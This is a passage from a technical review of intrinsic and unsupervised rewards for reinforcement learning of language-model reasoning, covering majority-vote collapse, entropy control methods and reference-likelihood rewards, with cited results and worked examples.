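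Training on small sets remained safe even when the votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was incorrect and had more than 40% of the votes. Training made the model certain of these wrong answers, but its accuracy on other competition problems still rose slightly, by about two percentage points or less on the 2024 AIME. The model can't have learned correct answers from these votes, but it may have learned to finish its responses and put the answer in the expected place, which accounted for much of the early gain in *No Free Lunch*. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

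These results favor test-time training, or training on the test questions themselves, as in the RENT experiments. In training on the 40 problems of the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, accuracy rose and then held steady for 600 steps, and it also rose on the 2024 AIME. Accuracy rose and then fell when the full set of 17,000 problems was used with the same batch size. But a general assistant keeps getting new questions, so it would need either repeated training or gains that carry over to those questions.

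### Why more problems make collapse more likely

On large training sets, accuracy on the training problems can fall almost to zero, including on problems where the original majority answer was right. If every problem converged separately to its original majority answer, accuracy would level off at that of majority voting, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single response.

The opposite can happen on small sets of problems. For example, He and colleagues used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Before training, voting among 1,024 responses gave an accuracy of 37.3%. After training, single responses averaged 48.9%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%. On some problems, a wrong majority must have become a right one, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. Both results suggest that problems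 affect one another during training.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models this influence mathematically. The model has $N$ yes-or-no problems, and problem $i$ has a logit $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, the logarithm of the odds of "yes". The parameter $u_i$ is specific to that problem, while $v$ is shared by all problems and $\lambda$ sets the strength of its effect. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preferred number, a habit of answering briefly, or anything else that shifts many answers in the same direction.

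With three samples per problem and a majority vote, the average push on a problem whose probability of "yes" is $p$ is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive if the model leans toward "yes" and negative if it leans toward "no". Over many updates with learning rate $\eta$, each logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems. The first term has a factor of $1/N$ because a problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up. The shared parameter changes at every step, so the second term doesn't shrink as the training set grows.

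At first, the shared pushes can cancel out. Suppose half the problems have a 62% probability of "yes" and half have 38%, so that $\overline{F} = 0$. If chance raises every logit by 0.1, the push from the problems leaning toward "yes" strengthens and the push from the others weakens, so the average becomes about +0.010 and the shift grows. If the problems start at 88% and 12% instead, the same shift makes the average about −0.004, and the shift shrinks. The boundary between the two cases is at 79% and 21%.

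Training is therefore a race. Each problem slowly becomes certain of its own answer, which makes it resistant to the shared push, but until then any common bias keeps growing. A larger $N$ slows the first process and not the second. The result is a critical number of problems,

$$N_c \approx \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2 \log\left(F^\star / F_0\right)}$$

where $F_0$ is the size of the push at the start, $F^\star = 0.096$ is its value at the boundary, and $\Lambda_c$ is about 2.6 in simulations. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting confidence of 62%, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. Above this size, the model ended up giving one answer to everything. Agreement reached 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two answers. The similarity to the threshold between 128 and 512 that He and colleagues found is a coincidence, because nobody has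 measured $\lambda$ in a language model.

Ding then trained a small Transformer without labels, for 100 passes over each training set, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Swapping the two halves of the input reverses the correct answer. One version of the network had this symmetry built in, so no parameter could push every answer toward "yes", and it never collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding added back a shared bias, and almost every run failed once the bias was strong enough. Because the experiment directly removed and restored the shared direction, it is good evidence that such a direction can cause collapse.

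A less drastic remedy was a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" equally common across each batch. It prevented the network from giving one answer to everything, but the answers still followed a pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy fell to chance. Measurements of the network before training ranked the risk of collapse in different runs fairly well but underestimated it. One network that appeared almost completely safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

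These experiments did not use pretrained language models, and few real tasks have a symmetry that would remove the shared direction so cleanly. But the explanation fits two observations from language models, the effect of training-set size and the faster collapse of models that start out uncertain. In the runs of He and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a version with further training on worked reasoning started with lower entropy and remained stable. The explanation may also apply to likelihood rewards. Padding raises the mean log-probability on almost any prompt, so nearly every training problem would reinforce it.

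### Collapse time as a measure of the model

Some models train for much longer than others before collapsing, so He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from verified rewards. They count the steps until the majority-vote reward agrees with the answer key on fewer than 1% of rollouts. At that point, nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers. The table compares this step count with gains on the 2024 AIME, in percentage points. The last column shows a common alternative predictor that requires no training. It is the chance that at least one of 256 responses is right, minus the chance that a single response is right.

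| Model | Steps to collapse | Gain from verified reward | Gain from 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

The order of the models is the same in the second and third columns, apart from a tie. The gain from verified rewards has a correlation of about 0.91 with collapse time and 0.81 with the 256 attempts. With only seven models, five of them from one family, that difference is weak evidence that collapse time is the better predictor. Measuring collapse time for all seven models requires about 1.2 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training with verified rewards.

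The paper says the measure needs no answer key. Training doesn't need one, but under the published definition, someone has to compare the votes with correct answers to know when collapse has happened. Developers might be able to watch for agreement to reach 100% instead, although a model whose votes are unanimous and correct would look the same.

The ranking may also depend on the experiment. In an appendix, smaller models consistently outlast larger ones, but in the table above the larger Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models lasted longer. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was also more stable than the ordinary one in the appendix, the reverse of their order in the table.

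### Checking answers instead of rewarding confidence

He et al. recommend instead rewarding something that is easier to check than to produce. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then checked it using instructions in a second prompt, and its verdict became the reward. Two Qwen3 base models trained this way on 4,000 puzzles for 500 to 600 steps both reached much higher accuracy than they did with the mean log-probability reward.

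Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as training favored expressions that the model wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered and remained above 50%, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. The approach depends on how well the model follows checking instructions. An instruction-tuned model started above 60% accuracy, rose above 80%, and worked with both checking prompts tested, while the base model of the same size worked with only one.

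A language model did the checking here, and its reliability dropped for a time, although the researchers argue that such checks remain reliable however good the policy becomes. Their claim is true of a program that evaluates an expression. Countdown is also an unusually favorable case, since a few lines of code can check a solution perfectly. The result is encouraging for tasks with a clear test of success, but a letter of condolence has no such test, and a model's judgment of one would be another prediction about what readers value.

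### Rewarding confidence more selectively

Other researchers have kept confidence as the reward but changed how training uses it. Lu and colleagues found that self-certainty becomes more uneven within responses during training, so a high average can hide uncertain passages. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of each response's tokens, the model improved quickly and then declined steeply, while rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement.

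The Selective Internal Feedback method sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain and computes the average self-certainty in several windows along that ranking. It then compares every pair of responses window by window. For example, if response A averages 30, 20 and 10 in three windows and response B averages 50, 15 and 8, B has the higher overall average, but A wins two of the three windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others in its group, and 0 otherwise. The method excludes responses that are too short, and a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update.

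The table shows average accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests after training on MATH. The results for Intuitor and the verified reward are from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best | Selective, final | Selective, best | Verified reward, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 26.9% | 27.6% |
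| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 39.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 46.6% | 43.8% |

The final checkpoints beat Intuitor's best ones for all three models, so the method clearly reduces the late decline. It may not eliminate the decline, since two of the three models finished 0.7 and 1.3 points below their best checkpoints. In separate test-time training runs of 80 steps, the gains lasted to the end. But He and colleagues found that even a plain majority vote is stable for 600 steps on a small set of test questions, so 80 steps is not a demanding test. These results suggest that the method delays collapse, but they don't show that it prevents it.

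There is also reason to expect trouble in longer runs. The minimum length rules out very short responses, and predictable filler doesn't improve the window with the least certain tokens. But filler does improve the other windows, because it pushes the uncertain tokens toward the bottom of the ranking. Padding could therefore still raise a response's reward, unless the response has to score best in every window.

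### Runs that stopped at their peak

All the unsupervised rewards that Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) used in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* eventually led to collapse, so they stopped each run at its highest validation accuracy. Finding that point requires some checked answers. They don't report how many steps it took to reach it.

Their experiments separate the effect of confidence from that of length. The table gives overall accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B, with responses limited to about 4,000 tokens. Collision probability is the chance that two independent draws from the next-token distribution give the same token. Rényi entropy here is the negative logarithm of that chance.

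| Reward | Effect on length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 41.0% |
| Verified reward | No direct effect | 62.6% |
| Shorter response, ignoring confidence | Strongly favors short responses | 63.1% |
| Low entropy, summed | Strongly favors short responses | 60.7% |
| Low Rényi entropy, summed | Weakly favors short responses | 59.9% |
| Low entropy, averaged | No direct effect | 55.7% |
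| High collision probability, summed | Favors long responses | Collapse from the start |

The best unsupervised reward was a penalty on length, which doesn't use the model's probabilities. It probably helped because shorter responses finish within the length limit more often, which is also the likely reason for Qwen3-4B's earlier gain on MATH500. Doubling the limit raised the untrained model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 9.2% to 28.1%. Training with the length penalty raised it to 36.7% under the original limit, so finishing in time probably accounts for much of the gain, but perhaps not all of it. With the longer limit, the Rényi reward did slightly better overall than the length penalty (68.9% versus 67.8%).

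The results also depended on the starting model. Every unsupervised reward made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse from the beginning. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved briefly and then collapsed.

To explain these differences, Zhang, Cheng and Chu sort tokens into three groups by how their entropy changes during training. Digits and symbols have low entropy, words such as "let" and "therefore" have medium entropy, and words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" have high entropy. Each run traces a path through a three-dimensional space whose coordinates are the groups' average entropies. Successful runs stay within a compact region, which the researchers call manifold envelopment. Failed runs either barely move or spread out widely. The region covered had a volume of 0.006 for Qwen3-8B with the collision reward and 8.1 for Llama with the summed entropy reward.

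This analysis describes the runs but doesn't fix them, and the researchers call the manifold a metaphor. They cut off each successful run at its peak, before the collapse that would have followed, so the analysis can show how a run that improves at first differs from one that never does, but not why the improvement ends.

### Choosing among responses without training

Using an internal score only to choose among finished responses avoids collapse, because the model's parameters never change. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a score based on where in a response the model is uncertain. Early uncertainty may mean the model is considering different approaches, while uncertainty near the end suggests it hasn't settled on an answer.

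The method marks stretches of uncertainty. A stretch begins at a token whose entropy is in the top 1% for that response and ends after two consecutive tokens in the bottom 80%. If stretch $j$ has $m_j$ tokens and its midpoint is at position $c_j$, the entropy centroid of a response with $L$ tokens is

$$C = \frac{\sum_j m_j c_j}{L \sum_j m_j}$$

A 1,000-token response with 30 uncertain tokens around position 200 and 10 around position 600 has a centroid of 0.30. With 10 around position 200 and 30 around position 600, the centroid would be 0.50. The method first discards responses whose centroids are far from the group's average, then picks the remaining response with the lowest centroid. In one illustrated problem, the median centroid was 0.47 for correct responses and 0.55 for incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped.

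With 64 candidates per problem, or 32 for programming, the chosen response was more accurate than an average one for all five models and six benchmarks in the main results. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 90.0% on the 2025 AIME, or about four of its 30 problems, and from 54.9% to 65.0% on a test of multi-step tasks with tools. Choosing by self-certainty instead gave 70.0% on the AIME, which is worse than an average response.

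The method had the highest score outright in only 19 of 30 comparisons, although the paper says it consistently outperforms the alternatives. For a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, a score based on confidence near the end of the response reached 46.7% on the AIME, compared with 40.0% for the centroid. The main comparison also omits majority voting, the obvious alternative when answers are single numbers.

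Choosing the best of 64 responses also limits how far an imperfect score can distort the output. The chosen responses have a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 nats from the model's ordinary ones, no matter how many requests the model answers, while training can keep moving the policy at every step. A single bad response with an extreme score can still be chosen, as in the earlier example of Goodhart's law with repetitive loops, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues discard outliers partly to remove repetition and gibberish. Another disadvantage is that the model has to write 64 responses for every one that a user reads, whereas a trained model needs to write only one.

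## Entropy and perplexity added to a verified reward

The methods in the last two sections try to improve reasoning by lowering entropy, but many researchers who train with checked answers try to keep it high, because a checker can identify a correct attempt however rare it is, as long as the model produces it at least once. Training a model on its own confidence provides no way to tell which attempt is right, so it can only reinforce the one the model already favors.

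Suppose only one approach solves a problem, and the model takes it in 5% of attempts. A group of eight rollouts then contains a correct one 34% of the time, and GRPO can reinforce it. If training on other problems makes the model more certain of its usual approach, and it takes the correct one in only 0.5% of attempts, only 4% of groups contain a correct rollout. The model learns nothing from the other groups because their rewards are all 0.

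### How accuracy rises as entropy falls

Entropy falls during training with verified rewards even though the reward doesn't depend on it. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no KL penalty or entropy term. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

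One type of curve fitted all of these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems and $H$ is the policy's average token entropy. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Since entropy can't go below zero, the formula implies that accuracy can't exceed $b - a$. With made-up constants of $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.80$, accuracy is 39% at an entropy of 0.5, 52% at 0.1 and 55% at zero. A model that has reached 0.1 could gain less than three more points, however long training continued.

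Cui and colleagues also used the curve to forecast the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models. They fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

But the fit doesn't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy. A verified reward moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, which usually raises accuracy and lowers entropy together. A confidence reward also lowers entropy, but accuracy eventually collapsed in He and colleagues' runs. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, because other teams saw different patterns with other starting models or off-policy data. The ceiling applies to training without entropy control. Cui and colleagues' own remedies produced higher accuracy at higher entropy, which a single curve of this form can't describe.

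### Why the updates lower entropy

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for the change in entropy at one position. It assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible choice $v$:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, A(v)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(v)$ is the advantage of choosing $v$. The formula holds for natural policy gradient; for the ordinary policy gradient, $A(v)$ is multiplied by $\pi(v)$. In both cases, entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when likely choices tend to earn above-average rewards.

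Suppose a policy has two choices with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so its entropy is 0.50 nats. If the likely choice is correct, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8 before any division by the standard deviation. The covariance is +0.22, and an update with $\eta = 0.5$ lowers the entropy to 0.39. If the unlikely choice is correct, the covariance is −0.22 and the same update raises the entropy to 0.60. Entropy falls again once the correct choice becomes the likely one.

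Pretrained models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so the first case is more common. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger for easy problems than for hard ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, reach a similar result without assuming separate parameters. They prove that reinforcing a response lowers entropy and discouraging it raises it, provided the response is probable enough. In their experiments, models were more confident in correct responses than in incorrect ones, and entropy fell. The two effects did not cancel, even though GRPO's advantages average zero within a group.

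GRPO's clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for random rewards and under certain conditions, that the upper limit on updates lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. The upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens. With the usual limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.01 stops contributing to the update once it passes 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. This may partly explain the finding by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues that a random reward under GRPO favors outputs the model was already likely to produce. A common remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28.

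### Limiting the updates that matter most

The traditional way to keep entropy up is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. Cui and colleagues found that the bonus had little effect at coefficients of 0.001 or less and made entropy explode at 0.01. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other baselines. A KL penalty toward the starting model also stabilized entropy but reduced accuracy.

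Their own methods restrict only the tokens that contribute most to the fall. Each token $y_i$ in a batch gets a score,

$$c_i = \big(\log \pi(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\big(A_i - \overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars are averages over the batch, so the average score is the covariance. Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.02% for the 32-billion one, and penalizes the policy for changing their probabilities. Such small shares are enough because the scores are extremely uneven. At the first training step of the smaller model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average score of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

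Likely tokens in correct responses have positive scores, but the highest scores probably belong to unlikely tokens in incorrect responses. If the average log-probability is −0.4, a token with a probability of 1 is 0.4 above average. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is about 2.6, so this token scores at most about 1.1. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a response with an advantage of −1 scores about 4.2. The two methods would then work largely by protecting unlikely tokens that happened to appear in incorrect responses.

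The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as the plateau it reached with GRPO. But when Cui and colleagues varied the strength of their methods, they found no relation between the resulting entropy and accuracy. They leave open whether there is a best level of entropy.

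### The few tokens where reasoning branches

Average entropy hides large differences between tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% were above 0.672. Entropy was typically lowest at word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas, where the preceding text nearly determines what comes next. It was highest at words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", where the reasoning can branch. The researchers call these forking tokens. Some of them became rarer when Zhang and colleagues rewarded confidence.

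Wang and colleagues then changed the sampling temperature separately for the two groups. Lowering it at forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it worked much better at forking tokens than elsewhere, where it could produce nonsense. This explains why a uniform entropy bonus works poorly, since the bonus also encourages uncertainty in the middle of a word or an equation, where the alternatives are mostly mistakes.

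They also trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They used DAPO, a version of GRPO that includes clip-higher and drops the KL penalty. Compared with training on all tokens, average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 64.4% for a 14-billion one. It barely changed for an 8-billion one, from 53.7% to 54.2%. Training the 8-billion model on only the other 80% worked much worse.

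Part of this result follows from how the updates work. A token that already has a probability of 0.999 contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so leaving out such tokens should do little harm. This doesn't explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher when they trained on 20% of tokens than on 10%, 50% or all of them. The evidence comes mainly from Qwen models. A Llama model solved only about 1% of the training problems until the researchers trained it on Qwen's solutions, and they consider its results less convincing.

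In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) keep the low-entropy tokens in the update because they think dropping them may make training unstable. They apply a KL penalty to these tokens and make it stronger where the covariance is high.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng et al., 2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage. As Cao and colleagues describe it, a cap on the term keeps it from reversing the direction of the update, and training treats the entropy as a constant. For example, a term of 0.2 at an uncertain position would raise the advantage from 1.73 to 1.93 in a correct response and from −0.58 to −0.38 in an incorrect one. The model would learn more from uncertain steps that led to a right answer and be penalized less for those that led to a wrong one.

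This differs from an ordinary entropy bonus, which directly pushes the token probabilities away from certainty. The entropy at a position is the same whichever token the model draws there, so without clipping, adding it to the advantage of every possible token would cancel out on average. The method's average effect must come from the limits on the added term, for instance if the cap allows a larger term when the advantage is larger.

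### Giving more weight to predictable rollouts

Perplexity can also adjust how much each rollout counts. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, multiply GRPO's advantages by a factor that is larger for rollouts with low perplexity:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i\,(1 - \alpha w_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of log-perplexity among rollouts for the same prompt, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A rollout whose log-perplexity is one standard deviation below the mean gets a factor of 1.01. This changes an advantage of 1.73 for a correct rollout to about 1.75, and an advantage of −0.58 for a wrong one to about −0.59. The factor increases both the reward for a predictable right answer and the penalty for a predictable wrong one.

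Average accuracy over four mathematics tests rose from 44.2% with GRPO to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 51.6% to 54.2% for its mathematical version. Deng and colleagues also tried the opposite factor, $1 + \alpha w_i$, which favors rollouts with high perplexity. It led to lower accuracy and much higher entropy, and about 7% of responses had quality problems, compared with about 3% for the factor that favors low perplexity.

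These quality problems were missing or repeated answer boxes, Chinese characters, and repetitive, garbled or irrelevant text. Simple programs detected the first two, and a language model looked for the third. No humans rated the responses, so the percentages are rates of visible defects and don't measure usefulness.

These results are compatible with the failure of low perplexity as the only reward. Deng and colleagues' factor would become negative only for a rollout more than 100 standard deviations above the mean, so in practice whether training encourages or discourages a response depends only on the answer checker. If all rollouts in a group are wrong, the factor has no effect, whereas a reward for low perplexity alone would make the most predictable wrong answer more likely. With the factor, repetitive filler in a wrong answer can only increase the penalty.

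Filler in a correct answer could still earn slightly more weight. Responses did become much longer, rising from an average of 969 to 1,841 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B. Deng and colleagues found more numbers, symbols and detailed steps in the longer responses, which suggests that the extra length wasn't just repetition. A larger uncertainty is whether changing the weights by only about 1% caused the whole improvement. Only repeated training runs could rule out luck as part of the explanation.

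Adding a statistic to the reward gives the statistic more influence than multiplying the advantage by it. With self-aligned reward, for example, two equally correct responses can have advantages of opposite sign.

### Ordering the training problems

A model can also compute the perplexity of a prompt before writing any response. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this perplexity to choose training problems in a method called PREPO. Prompts with lower perplexity tended to be easier, but the relation was weak, and a hard problem in familiar wording can still have low perplexity. Across six models, the rank correlation between a prompt's perplexity and the share of its 16 responses that were correct ranged from −0.17 to −0.23.

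At each step, PREPO sorts 1,280 candidate prompts by perplexity and trains on 256 of them. Over training, its selection moves steadily from the most predictable prompts to the least predictable. Starting with predictable prompts makes entropy fall quickly. To counteract this, PREPO weights each rollout by its average token entropy divided by the batch average. In one example, the weights ranged from 0.73 to 1.65.

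The table compares PREPO with training on a random 20% of the prompts. Accuracy is an average over four mathematics tests for the Qwen models and two for Llama.

| Model | Random: accuracy | Random: rollouts | PREPO: accuracy | PREPO: rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 716,000 | 35.6% | 304,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.9% | 3.0 million | 36.2% | 1.1 million |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 905,000 | 39.6% | 540,000 |
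| Qwen3-4B | 71.3% | 553,000 | 76.0% | 348,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6% | 266,000 | 36.6% | 115,000 |

PREPO saves many rollouts, but it is less clear how much of the saving comes from prompt perplexity. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ordering without entropy weights reached 36.8% with the same number of rollouts as PREPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper lists the same four test scores for the ordering alone as for random selection, which may be a copying error.

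PREPO's entropy weights also run in the opposite direction to Deng and colleagues' factor, since a model's token entropy and the log-perplexity of its own text are about equal on average. PREPO gives more weight to uncertain rollouts and Deng and colleagues' factor gives more to predictable ones, yet both papers report better results than their baselines. The methods are not exact opposites, because PREPO compares rollouts across different prompts and uses much stronger weights. Still, both results would be hard to explain if low or high entropy directly measured response quality.

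Cao and colleagues order problems by semantic entropy instead, starting with those on which the model's final answers agree most. Unlike prompt perplexity, semantic entropy requires generating several responses to each problem before training, but it measures disagreement about the answer itself.

### Changing the target during training

Some methods set a target for entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that adjusts an entropy bonus to keep entropy above a fixed threshold. Entrocraft, by Li and colleagues, lets the target change over time. When entropy is below the target range, the update leaves out rollouts with positive advantages, so it only discourages responses, which tends to raise entropy. When entropy is above the range, the update leaves out rollouts with negative advantages.

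A fixed entropy target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. By then the model gave few wrong answers, and the method needs wrong answers to raise entropy. Steadily lowering the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 over training worked best.

With this schedule, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 53.0% on three mathematics tests, compared with 47.2% for GRPO, 47.0% for GRPO with an entropy bonus and 48.2% with Clip-Cov. The paper reports this average as 53.5%, but the three scores in its table average 53.0%. When Li and colleagues added Entrocraft to another variant of GRPO, the gain was smaller, from 47.4% to 49.8%. In a longer run of 400,000 samples, GRPO's accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed between 9% and 10%, while Entrocraft's reached 16.2%.

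The best schedule thus ended at low entropy. Deng and colleagues suggest why the useful level of entropy might change during training. Early on, entropy fell mainly in incorrect responses, and the tokens whose entropy fell most had nothing to do with mathematics, such as "ornament" and "flirt". Formatting errors and garbled text also became rarer. Much of the early drop in entropy therefore came from ruling out text that no solution needed. Later, most token probabilities hardly changed, and learning was concentrated in uncertain steps of the reasoning.

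The useful level of entropy also varies within a response. Deng and colleagues found high entropy near the beginning and the end. Replacing an uncertain early token with the model's next most likely token often changed accuracy a lot, because the model was still choosing an approach. Replacing late tokens had less effect. Late entropy was higher in wrong responses than in right ones, which fits the RENT paper's finding about confidence in the final answer.

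Entropy is therefore a poor guide to quality without accuracy measurements. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that their ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by test scores. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500. A Clip-Cov run of the same size fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses reached the length limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes productive runs with low entropy and a run without Clip-Cov that maintained its entropy while its accuracy fluctuated.

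A model can have the same entropy when choosing between two sound proofs as when choosing between a right digit and a wrong one. A reward based on entropy alone therefore encourages or discourages both kinds of uncertainty together. The methods in this section can work because they also check the answer, which distinguishes the two, at least in mathematics and programming, where nearly all of these experiments took place.

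## Rewarding how well the model predicts a reference text

For many tasks where a program cannot check the answer, someone has already written a good response, such as a published chapter or a worked proof. Several teams use such a response as a reference text. The model reasons first, and its reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the reference.

### Scoring words the model didn't write

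For a prompt $x$, reasoning $z$ and a reference text $y^*$, the general reward is

$$r(x,z) = \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

If the reasoning raises the reference's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The second term is the same for every rollout on a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, and many methods leave it out.

The policy's own words appear in this formula only as context for predicting a fixed text, so making a line of reasoning more probable doesn't change its reward. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a policy that went from 60% to 99% "yes" gained the same log-probability reward whether "yes" was right or wrong. With a reference text, the same change raises the reward's first term from −0.51 to −0.01 if the reference is "yes" and lowers it from −0.92 to −4.61 if the reference is "no".

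The policy can still raise its score without reasoning better, by learning to predict the reference directly. The gradient of the expected log-probability has a term for each route:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big]$$

The first term reinforces reasoning that makes the reference more likely. The second is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference. Computing the score with a frozen model removes the second term.

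### Replacing the answer checker

VeriFree applies this idea to questions with short answers. Its reward is the probability of the reference answer, not its logarithm. Suppose the model gives the reference a probability of 0.3 after some reasoning. A checker that looks for an exact match would give a reward of 1 for 30% of sampled answers and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree would give 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's is less noisy and doesn't require sampling an answer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), VeriFree's developers report that it matches or surpasses training with checkers on mathematics and on two broad tests of knowledge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

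RLPR instead averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens. Raising the probability of one token in a ten-token answer from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.009 to this average, and so does raising it from 0.90 to 0.99. The mean log-probability would rise by 0.23 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so a logarithmic reward puts far more weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

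*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards on two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 on MATH, averaged over two runs for the reinforcement learning methods. The model either gave its most likely answer or sampled one at a temperature of 1.

| Training | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, sampled answer | Perplexity of reference answer |
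|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 |
| Verified reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

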